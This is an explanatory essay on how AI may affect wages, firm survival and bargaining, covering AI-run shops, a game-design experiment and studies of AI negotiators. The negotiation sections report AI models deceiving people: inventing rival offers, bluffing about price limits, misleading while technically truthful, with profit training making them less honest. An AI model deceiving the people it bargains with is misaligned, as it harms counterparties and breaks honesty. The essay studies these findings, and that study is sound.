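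Some readers who replied to Tabarrok focused on the cost of keeping a worker alive. A human body uses about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 calories a day. If 10 watts could run an AI that does better work, an employer would get more by spending the money on AI. Another reader noted that raising and training a new human worker takes about 20 years and several hundred thousand dollars, while copying an AI takes minutes. The supply of AI workers can therefore grow quickly wherever they are even slightly cheaper than people.

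Tabarrok's point about spending is harder to answer, because rich owners who want human waiters, musicians or nurses could pay them far more than the cost of an AI replacement. Korinek and Suh find that enough such jobs, which they call "nostalgic", could keep wages growing even after AI can do everything. But this protection comes from people's preferences, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that those preferences will last or support enough jobs.

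### The American labour market in 2026

American workers' share of income fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). A separate measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

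AI cannot explain most of the long decline in workers' share of national income, because most of the fall since 2000 came before ChatGPT and similar systems existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the Bureau's measure has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. AI may have contributed to the drop in 2026, but we cannot tell from the share alone, because it also changes with profits, interest rates and the mix of industries.

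Wages can rise even as workers' share of output falls. If output grows by 30% while workers' share drops from 60% to 50%, their total pay still rises by about 8%. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation in the United States would reduce the labour share but raise average wages, though pay could fall in some sectors. In Restrepo's model, too, the labour share shrinks while wages are higher than before AGI. A better test of Barnett's fear than the labour share would be whether an hour's pay buys less housing, energy and food.

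Evidence on hiring is more closely related to AI. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, an organisation co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The study found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

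The figure of 1.5 million assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. The researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing also suggests other causes. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the start of job losses in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared and few firms could have automated much with it. Output in those sectors has kept growing, which is consistent with automation but also with companies running more efficiently after hiring too many people.

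The study's figures on entry-level jobs come closer to isolating the effect of AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed. Higher interest rates affect every industry, so they alone would not obviously produce this difference. But industries that adopted AI early may also have hired the most during the pandemic. A stronger test would compare jobs within the same company whose tasks AI can take over with jobs whose tasks it can't.

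## Would buyers and investors choose AI-run firms over human-run ones?

Most buyers would probably choose an AI-run firm once it offered a better or cheaper product, and investors would probably do the same if its profits were higher. Buyers in the *Creative destruction* experiment already preferred computer games designed by AI. But running a whole business is harder, and two AI-run shops that opened in 2026 are losing money.

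### How markets select firms

Markets can replace one kind of firm with another even if nobody plans it. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compared the process to natural selection. Profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. In one of his examples, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers who happened to pick that road are still moving.

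Alchian applied the same reasoning to employment. Suppose wages rise and no firm changes how it works. Firms that already used less labour relative to machinery now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average surviving firm employs fewer people per machine. Cheap AI would have a similar effect, because it also makes human labour expensive compared with the alternative.

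Suppose two firms each charge $100 for the same job, which costs the human-run firm $90 and the AI-run firm $50. The AI-run firm then cuts its price to $80. If the human-run firm matches that price, it loses $10 on every job, and if it doesn't, its customers can save $20 by leaving. One customer's business is too small to keep the firm open, so it may close even if most of its customers want it to survive.

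Differences in profit also compound over time. Suppose both firms start with $1 million of capital and reinvest everything they earn, but the AI-run firm earns 15% a year and the human-run firm earns 5%. The AI-run firm will own 71% of their combined capital after ten years and 94% after 30. The human-run firm's capital will have more than quadrupled in those 30 years, so in a growing market a firm can lose most of its share without shrinking. The change will happen faster if outside investors also move their money to the more profitable firm.

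The outcome also depends on how many people try each kind of firm. Alchian distinguished the chance that a type of firm appears from the chance that it survives once it exists. AI could make new types of firm more likely to appear by making companies very cheap to start. In September 2026 the startup Andon Labs released a research preview, with a waiting list, of Pion, an AI agent it designed to run any company without human help, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). If people used such tools to start thousands of firms, the survivors could transform a market even if most failed. Other firms would then copy the survivors. Alchian expected businesses to imitate each other's successes imperfectly, but the owner of a successful AI-run firm could copy its software exactly.

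### Where selection is weak

In Alchian's account, a firm can survive without being as efficient as possible, provided it makes a profit against its actual competitors. Human-run firms can therefore last wherever cheaper rivals cannot reach their customers. The law may require a licensed person to approve a building's design. A new hospital or railway may cost a rival too much to build. The only vet in a remote valley can charge more than a city vet, and some customers will stay with a firm they like, as ten of the tax preparer's clients did. A family that owns its business outright can also accept a lower return than outside investors would.

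Most of these barriers protect the firm but not its staff. A hospital with no local competitor can still automate its billing department, and it can keep the savings because no rival is forcing it to cut prices. Barriers can also work against people later. If an AI-run firm becomes the only supplier in a region, the start-up costs that once kept it out will keep human-run rivals out.

### An experiment with real payments

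Customer loyalty would offer wider protection if people preferred things made by other people. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested whether they do in *Creative destruction*, using 1,025 US participants and more than 1,600 computer games. They also tested whether people are better than AI at judging what other people will enjoy.

In the first of three studies, 296 people each designed three games. Each game began as a plain black-and-white one, such as a version of Tetris or Pong, and the participant sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent to improve it. Participants could play each new version before deciding what to change. For the AI-designed games, the researchers asked another AI model to make the basic game more creative, engaging and fun, and passed its single reply to the same coding agent. This model could not test the game or revise its idea. Because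 AI wrote the code in both cases, the experiment compared human and AI ideas, not programming skill.

The same people then became buyers. Each stated the most they would pay to play someone else's game, instead of the basic version, for at least a minute. A computer drew a random price of up to $1. If the price was below the buyer's maximum, the buyer paid the drawn price and played the new game. Otherwise, the buyer paid nothing and played the basic one. These rules give buyers a reason to state their true maximum, since they may pay more than the game is worth to them if they overstate it and may miss a bargain if they understate it. Designers received the buyer's stated maximum as a bonus.

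Buyers were willing to pay an average of $0.47 for the AI's games and $0.37 for the human-designed ones. To see whether experts would do better, the researchers recruited 180 creative professionals, including 51 from the video-game industry, and had 549 other buyers value the professionals' games. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual answers vary.

| Designer | Words of instruction per game | Willingness to pay, compared with AI games | Quality rating, compared with AI games |
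|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 60 | 0.31 lower | 0.34 lower |
| Professionals | 89 | 0.16 lower | 0.21 lower |
| AI | 235 | – | – |

The professionals narrowed the gap but did not close it. Buyers rated the AI's games as more fun, more polished and more creative than either group's games. The researchers found no set of outstanding human designers whose games beat the AI's best. People made better games after watching the AI design one, but buyers still valued the AI's games more.

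Some buyers knew whether a person or an AI had designed each game. On average, they valued the AI's games 6.0 cents more than the human ones, compared with 6.8 cents more among buyers who did not know, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Buyers who did not know could not tell the two kinds apart, putting the chance that a person had designed a game at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. It also made no measurable difference whether buyers knew that their money would go to the human designer.

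The published figures imply a margin of error of about six cents either way on the effect of disclosure, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for human designers. But buyers who knew which games the AI had designed still clearly preferred them, so any such preference was too weak to change the outcome.

The designers did not expect this. Before seeing the AI's work, amateurs predicted its games would sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals predicted 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game. Workers this confident have little reason to retrain before they lose their jobs. Owners who share their confidence may keep a human design team until the firm is losing customers.

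The experiment covered one cheap product that people used for about a minute. The participants came from an online research platform, and those in the first study were younger and better educated than Americans in general. More than four-fifths of them already used AI tools. Buyers never met the designers, and designers had no chance to build a following. The researchers expect the results to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about bestselling books and music.

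### How much extra would buyers have to pay?

Other studies have found that buyers do care who made a product. According to *Creative destruction*, people usually value a human-made product more when they can see the effort behind it. One study it cites, by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021), found that the preference for human over robotic labour is stronger for symbolic purchases, which people make partly to express something. A wedding ring is more likely to be a symbolic purchase than a minute of Tetris is, so these findings may be compatible with the game experiment.

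Customers' preference for human work protects a human-run firm only if they will pay enough extra to cover the difference in price. In the earlier bookkeeping example, a shop owner willing to pay 20% more than the AI-run firm's $60 for a human bookkeeper would pay $72, far less than the human-run firm's $400. But if a café replaced its manager with AI and cut the price of a coffee from $4.00 to $3.80, a customer willing to pay 6% more to support a human-run café would still buy from one that charged $4.00.

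This kind of preference therefore protects people best where AI saves little money, as in services that still need people to do physical work. It also protects jobs customers can see. Someone who chooses a restaurant for its waiters may not care whether AI does the accounts.

Freelance websites offer some evidence from a real market. Studies cited in *Organizing Intelligence* found that jobs and freelancers' earnings on these sites fell after generative AI arrived, while the remaining work became more complex. Freelancers lost this work even though some buyers probably used an AI tool themselves instead of hiring an AI-run firm.

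### Why market size matters

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Alex Imas, Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind use an economic model to work out which markets AI firms would take over. The model separates competence (skill at individual tasks) from coordination (how well workers combine their efforts as a firm grows).

Human teams can beat an AI that is better than any of their members working alone. In the main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model measures competence by the harmonic mean, an average that gives most weight to the weaker skill, so each of them alone has a competence of only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 at both has a competence of 4, which is more than twice that of either person alone but less than the firm's.

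Coordination determines how large a firm should be. A growing firm can divide its work more finely, but its workers also spend more time keeping one another informed. With the numbers in the example, the most productive size is:

Best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination score) − 1

| Average coordination score | Most productive number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
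| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If AI agents score above 1, an AI firm produces more per agent as it grows, so its cost per unit keeps falling. But it needs customers for the extra output. The model therefore includes a "deep" market, where buyers will take any quantity at the same price, and a "niche" market, where they will take at most 200 units. One giant AI firm ends up with almost all of the deep market. In the niche market, no firm can grow large enough to get the full cost advantage, so human firms can survive.

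A niche in this sense is a market with limited demand. A workshop that makes spare parts for a rare tractor would qualify even if its customers did not care who made the parts. The small number of customers protects the workshop, but that protection would disappear if a cheap, flexible AI firm could serve thousands of small markets at once. The example does not account for this possibility.

People may also earn very little in a niche. If AI becomes better than everyone at both tasks but still coordinates only about as well as people do, the coders and writers in the example move to the niche market. Their wage falls to 0.39, compared with 4.15 before AI and 0.25 for staying out of these jobs. They keep working in the niche even when AI is better at everything, including coordination, but the researchers do not model what happens if AI keeps improving after it first reaches that level.

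### Gradual and sudden job losses

People can lose their jobs gradually if they work alongside AI, or all at once if they and the AI work in separate firms. *Organizing Intelligence* simulates both cases. In the first, the firm replaces people bit by bit as the AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3.

In the second simulation, twelve coders and writers compete with AI-only firms. The AI's task scores stay at 4 and only its coordination improves. When its coordination score reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper, the human firms disappear and all twelve people lose their jobs at once. Tests of the AI's skill at individual tasks would not have predicted this, because that skill never changed.

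AI agents are still poor at working together. Research cited in *Organizing Intelligence* suggests that doubling the number of agents raises their combined output by only about 39% to 60%. In the model, the limit on firm size disappears only if doubling the agents at least doubles their output. In other tests, teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when handing over work or did not check results properly. A group of agents can finish a job sooner, however, and the output figures leave out this benefit.

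The researchers do not expect a single AI firm to take over a real market as one does in the model. Regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and fixed supply contracts would probably prevent it. But AI-run firms could displace many human-run ones without any AI-run firm becoming a monopoly.

### AI-run shops

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested whether its Claude models could run a small business. An AI shopkeeper called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, and at first it lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. According to Anthropic, it also missed easy profits, including an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

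By December 2025, newer models and better software, including a customer record system, had largely ended the loss-making weeks. Anthropic reported that the project had also expanded to New York and London. But Claudius was still easy to manipulate. Its customers were also mostly Anthropic's own staff, so the shop probably faced less competition than one on a busy street.

Andon Labs, which supplied the technology for the vending machines, later opened businesses that serve the general public. Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries, and people do the physical work. When the company's café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers.

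The café opened in Stockholm in April 2026 under Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, internet and outdoor seating permits without much trouble, but was bad at routine ordering. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and canned tomatoes that no dish used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink.

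Six months later the café was still unprofitable. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026).

Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, has done no better. Its AI manager, Luna, runs on Claude and started with $100,000 in April 2026. By September Luna had $60,000 left, and sales were far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter's account relayed by Slashdot. The reporter visited on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers and little worth buying. A human clerk said he was almost running the shop himself, but he also called Luna a decent manager.

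Both managers had trouble keeping track of earlier decisions. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona over-ordered because old purchases had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself. This trouble may help explain why AI did so badly in these shops after doing so well in the game experiment, since running a shop takes months of decisions that fit together and designing a game took one good idea.

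The losses do not prove that human managers would have done better, because many new shops lose money and Andon Labs did not open matching shops with human managers. The café's main problem is a lack of customers. If its average sale is $10, it takes in less than $100 a day, which would not cover a human manager's wages.

A few shops are also a very small sample. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel to show how far luck can explain survival. A million pairs of people toss coins against each other, and each pair stops when the scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by chance alone. A long-lived firm may likewise owe its survival to luck, so to judge a type of firm we need to know how many people tried it.

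It is also hard for AI to outperform people at running cafés and shops, because it replaces only the manager and the owner still pays for rent, stock and human staff. An AI-run firm should have a larger advantage in bookkeeping, translation or software, where AI can do nearly all the work. A fairer test would be to start many such firms, half managed by AI and half by people, and compare their profits after a year.

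### Do investors prefer firms with fewer employees?

Investors have reason to favour firms with few employees only if those firms earn more. The first accountancy firm to automate can charge close to the old price and keep most of the savings. Once its rivals have automated too, competition passes the savings on to customers, and the firm's investors earn an ordinary return. They still would not want to go back to a firm with a large human staff, because its costs would be higher than its rivals'.

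Research cited in *Organizing Intelligence* found that startups built around AI have 25% fewer staff than other startups of the same age, and roughly 15% lower shares of managers and entry-level workers. This fits the idea that investors reward small teams, but the founders may just need fewer people to build the same product. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing startups with similar products and sales but different numbers of employees to see which raised more money.

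Investors who care about jobs could accept lower returns. But many people invest through pension funds and do not choose individual companies. A bookkeeper's pension fund might invest in the AI-run firm that is taking her clients, because the fund managers' job is to earn a good return for her retirement.

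## Who gets the gains when AI negotiates with people?

Most of the gains usually go to the side that would lose less by walking away, and the split of the rest depends on skill and patience. AI could have all of these advantages over people. So far, general-purpose AI models have often bargained gently, but a model that researchers trained to get good prices took almost twice as large a share of the gains as a leading general-purpose model.

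Negotiation matters wherever there is no fixed price, as with many wages, rents and supply contracts. AI already handles some negotiations. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) notes that Walmart uses AI chatbots to negotiate with suppliers and that the fashion retailer ASOS has used a bot called Nibble to haggle with customers.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions for a reasonable split. It should leave no gains unused, and it should treat both sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which either side measures its gains, or on options that neither side would have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Under that rule, the two sides choose the deal with the largest product of their gains, each measured from that side's disagreement point.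 If both sides care only about money, each gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus.

The asymmetric form drops the requirement to treat both sides alike. It maximises (person's gain)ᵃ × (AI's gain)¹⁻ᵃ, which gives:

Person's share = person's disagreement point + a × surplus

Here a is the person's share of the surplus. It is ½ in Nash's original version and falls towards zero as the AI becomes a better bargainer relative to the person. The formula does not explain what makes someone a better bargainer.

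Suppose a teacher and an AI-run firm can earn 100 by offering a language course together. The teacher could earn 30 elsewhere and the firm could earn 10 without her, so the surplus is 60. If they split the surplus evenly, she gets 30 + 30 = 60.

| Situation | Teacher's fallback | AI firm's fallback | Surplus | Teacher's part of the surplus | Teacher gets | AI firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
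| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 60 | 50% | 60 | 40 |
| Her other work dries up | 5 | 10 | 85 | 50% | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| The firm also bargains better | 5 | 10 | 85 | 10% | 13.5 | 86.5 |
| The split stays even, but the firm barely needs her | 5 | 90 | 5 | 50% | 7.5 | 92.5 |

When the teacher's other work dries up, the surplus grows from 60 to 85, but only because her income without the firm falls from 30 to 5. In the last two rows, she accepts less than the 30 she could once have earned without the firm, because refusing would leave her with 5. If AI competition caused her other work to dry up, the difference between 30 and 5 is the gap Mohseni describes between the no-interaction baseline and the disagreement point.

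The last row is the worst for her even though the firm takes only half the surplus. Experienced negotiators also tend to rate a good fallback above skill. Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, quotes the takeover lawyer Martin Lipton, who estimated that bringing in a rival bidder early is worth about 50%, while better haggling at the end is worth 1% or 2%. But his rough estimate was for company takeovers, where both sides usually hire skilled negotiators. The skill gap between an AI and a tenant or job applicant could be much wider.

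### What a superhuman negotiator could do without lying

A better negotiator could judge more accurately how far the other side will go. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes an AI seller, trained to bargain, that offered a baby product to three AI buyers at a list price of $34.99. Two buyers stuck to low opening bids, while the third raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00. The seller inferred from that single raise that the third buyer had room to pay more, concentrated on it, and eventually got $32.50. The buyer's secret budget was $38.37. An AI with access to someone's past purchases could make a good guess at how much they would pay before the conversation began.

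Patience can be just as valuable. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which two sides take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and both lose something by waiting. Suppose the teacher has rent to pay, so money one round later is worth only 90% as much to her, while for the AI firm it is worth 99% as much. Whoever makes a proposal needs to offer the other side only what it could get by refusing and making its own proposal in the next round. If T is the teacher's share when she proposes and F is the firm's share when it proposes, then:

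T = 1 − 0.99 × F

F = 1 − 0.90 × T

The solution is T = 0.09 and F = 0.92, so the teacher gets about 9% of the surplus if she proposes first and 8% if the firm does. If both sides valued later money at 90%, whoever proposed first would get 53%. A difference in patience alone could therefore produce a split as lopsided as the one in the table's third row. The firm would not have to wait, because in this model both sides can foresee the result and agree at once.

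A company can also choose how patient its AI acts. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts. The levels of patience in the agents' instructions explained 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment was designed to produce. A supplier that urgently needs cash could therefore tell its agent to bargain as if it were in no hurry, although the supplier would still bear the cost of any delay.

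AI could also make firm commitments. A human salesperson who calls an offer final may give in if the customer gets up to leave. But a company can program its AI never to go below a certain price and leave customers nobody else at the company to negotiate with. Once a customer believes this, she can only take the offer or leave it.

But commitments can also prevent good deals. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) shows that two agents can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to agree. Suppose each insists on an even split of the gains, and the product costs $40 to make. If the seller's agent thinks the product is worth $100 to the buyer, it will demand $70. If the buyer's agent puts the value at $80, it will pay at most $60. They will not trade, although both sides would gain at a price of $65.

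Finally, AI could set a separate price for each customer. Suppose a repair costs $20 to provide, and three customers would pay up to $100, $70 and $40 for it.

| | One price for everyone ($70) | Each customer pays their limit |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy | 2 | 3 |
| Seller's profit | $100 | $150 |
| Customers' total gain | $30 | $0 |

Individual pricing lets the third customer get a repair and raises total gains from $130 to $150, but the seller takes all $150. The effect is smaller in practice because sellers cannot know each customer's limit exactly. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), who estimated that individual prices raised profit by 19% over the best single price and cut customers' total gain by 23%. More than 60% of customers paid less than before, so the losses fell on the minority who paid more.

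### Where persuasion stops being fair dealing

A fair negotiator may keep her limit secret, choose which true facts to emphasise and refuse a deal she dislikes. She may not invent a rival offer, because the buyer would then pay more on the basis of a false claim. Some older AI models made up such offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that in simulated house sales, one small OpenAI model invented one in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for the human negotiators.

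Bluffing about one's own limit is less clear-cut. The AI seller of baby products told a buyer it could not accept less than $34.99, then accepted $32.50. Many people would call this ordinary haggling, and experienced buyers expect it. But the statement was false, so an AI that followed a strict rule against lying could not have made it.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rated the honesty of AI negotiators on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means outright lying, 1 means misleading while technically telling the truth, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being fully helpful even against the agent's own interest. Models that knew both sides' limits averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, as judged by another AI model. In one case, a seller that could have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice described $1.95 as a fair price.

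An AI can also manipulate people without saying anything false. A useful test is whether a tactic would still work if the other person knew about it. A buyer who mentions a cheaper competitor passes this test, because the competitor's price matters even if the seller knows why the buyer brought it up. A seller that holds back an offer until a customer's messages suggest she is tired and upset fails it, because she would probably put off the decision if she knew. An AI that talks to millions of people could learn many such tactics, and outsiders would find them hard to spot because each conversation is private.

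The test does not cover every kind of unfairness. A driver who breaks down at night may have to pay triple for a tow. She knows why the price is high and pays it anyway. This is hard bargaining, not manipulation, though some people would still call it exploitation.

Developers have not settled how hard AI negotiators should bargain. Loupia (2026), in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. How AI negotiators behave will partly depend on training. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its own profit, it got better deals but became less honest. Training the buyer and seller together also reduced their combined gains. A company that rewards its AI only for profit may therefore get one that breaks the rules.

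### Experiments with human negotiators

Fu and colleagues tested how an AI bargains with people when nobody has trained it to win. In March 2026, 78 participants at the University of Osaka played ten rounds of a bargaining game based on Rubinstein's, some against each other and some against GPT-5.4. The two players had up to three turns to agree on how to divide 100 points. Each refusal reduced the value of the points by 40% for the player who had made the first offer and by 60% for the other.

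If both players cared only about points, the first player should offer just 16. In the third turn, that player could demand everything, which would be worth 36 after two delays. So in the second turn, the other player would have to offer 60, which is also worth 36 after one delay, and would keep 40, which is worth only 16 after that delay. An opening offer of 16 matches that.

| Who made the opening offer | Who received it | Points offered |
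|---|---|---|
| Purely selfish player (theory) | Anyone | 16 |
| Person | Person | 41.7 on average |
| Person | GPT-5.4 | 38.2 on average |
| GPT-5.4 | Person | 40 in 128 of 130 cases |

GPT-5.4 therefore treated people about as well as they treated each other. This may have been wise, since people rejected about 14% of its offers even though most were for 40 points. Waiting a turn cut the value of a person's points by 60%, so people who refused would have ended up with less than they had turned down even if GPT-5.4 had accepted their counteroffers.

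This willingness to give up some of their own gains to punish unfair offers gives people some protection, but it weakened when other people stood to gain from the AI's earnings. In a version where a participant's pay could depend on what an AI had earned, people accepted 98% of its uneven offers, compared with 86% when its points went to nobody. Most commercial AI agents work for someone, so the companies that use them may meet less resistance than a self-interested AI would.

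People may also bargain harder against AI because it is AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people played in groups of three to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some as AI. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round, mostly because they got worse terms in the deals they joined. The gap was similar whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself or for a human. A company could avoid these lower earnings by hiding that its negotiator was an AI, but that would be deceptive.

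In other settings, people give way to AI more readily. Fu and colleagues cite scenario experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), in which consumers adjusted their counteroffers less when dealing with algorithms because they thought an algorithm's offers were more accurate. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds. Fu and colleagues also describe experiments by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people playing retailers bought stock from AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between two people. But when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers, the AI suppliers got higher prices.

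AI has also done well against skilled negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) used business-school negotiation cases and 167 sessions with people at an elite business school, and found that leading AI agents performed at the level of MBA students. *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* reports that agents built by the researchers outperformed trained Yale MBAs. These results are strong evidence that AI can match good human negotiators, at least in cases with clear rules and scoring, but they do not show that AI can take 90% of the surplus from them.

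But some AI sellers have been very easy to exploit. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

Who gets the gains depends heavily on the type of AI. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) used the same trading game to compare people, language models, and agents that calculated their best move from probabilities. The language models accepted most offers, and people made concessions to be fair. The calculating agents pushed for as much as possible and often refused offers.

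Training can also make language models much tougher negotiators. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a fairly small Qwen model to buy from a simulated seller. It took 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, while GPT-5.4 at high reasoning took 44%. GPT-5.4's gentle bargaining in the Osaka experiment may therefore reflect how its developers trained it more than any limit on what AI can do. A good test would be to have a profit-trained model bargain with people for real money.

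AI can also help both sides by increasing the surplus. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some pairs had reached a deal, a neutral AI interviewed each side in private and suggested a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. The pairs accepted 87% of these proposals, most of which kept the price and added other terms. A buyer who urgently needs the domain will hide her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, she can safely admit that she wants a quick handover, and the seller may want one too.

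### When both sides use AI

If people use their own AI agents, the split of the gains may depend on whose agent is better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings for a week. Each person got a $100 budget and had an interview with Claude that lasted less than ten minutes. The agents then bargained without human involvement.

The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Deals took effect in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

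For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with an average price of about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair (4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale with a midpoint of 4). Of the 28 people whom each model represented once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the goods and prices Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

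People can therefore lose out to a better agent without noticing. This is not very surprising when the gap is a few dollars, since a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike normally can't know that another agent would have got $65. The estimates may overstate Opus's skill at haggling, because it may also have been better at finding good opportunities. Since AI represented both sides of every deal, *Project Deal* measured the gap between two AI agents, not between AI and people.

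Other studies suggest that a stronger model does not always get a better deal. Liang and Xu found that when buying from the same seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 37.9% of the surplus and its weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the worst seller when it faced other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the surplus. A company that chose its sales agent by general ability could therefore give more of the surplus to its customers.

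Better information did not help the models much either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that in all five models they tested, the side that knew the other's limit got less of the surplus, although in theory it should get most of it. For example, when only the seller knew both limits, Claude Opus 4.7 got 69% of the surplus as the buyer. The less-informed side made more extreme opening offers, while the better-informed side started closer to the middle and conceded more. Training models for profit could change this, so it would be unwise to rely on this pattern to protect people.

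### What limits how much AI can take?

Competition between AI sellers is the strongest protection for buyers. Suppose a service is worth $100 to a customer and costs $10 to provide. A lone seller who can take 90% of the $90 surplus will charge $91. If a rival offers the same service for $20, the customer can gain $80 by buying from the rival. The first seller and the customer then bargain over only the remaining $10, and a seller who takes 90% of that can charge only $19.

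This protection fails if one company controls something scarce, or if switching is slow and expensive. It may also fail if rivals use similar pricing software that learns not to undercut the others. It also protects people only as buyers. When people sell their work, competition from AI weakens their bargaining position because it gives employers a better alternative to hiring them.

Posted prices protect people who are bad at bargaining, because everyone pays the same. They do little against a monopolist, who can post a high price. They also work poorly for jobs, houses and legal settlements, because each case is different. Sellers can get around posted prices with personal discounts. For example, a store might list a repair at $100 and send most customers a coupon, each for a different amount.

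Customers who discover such price differences may punish the seller. Xie cites an experiment by Anderson and Simester (2010) on customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. But customers can react this way only if they see other prices, and their anger matters less to a seller who does not expect them back.

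People could cancel out much of an AI's advantage in skill by using a good agent of their own. In the table's third row, an agent that restored an even split would raise the teacher's share from 13.5 to 47.5. But people may be reluctant to hand over control. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) let people bargain with help from an AI adviser that recommended moves, a coach that commented on their plans, or a delegate that acted for them and whose moves they couldn't veto. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of more than 200 people in which participants preferred an adviser but got better results from a delegate.

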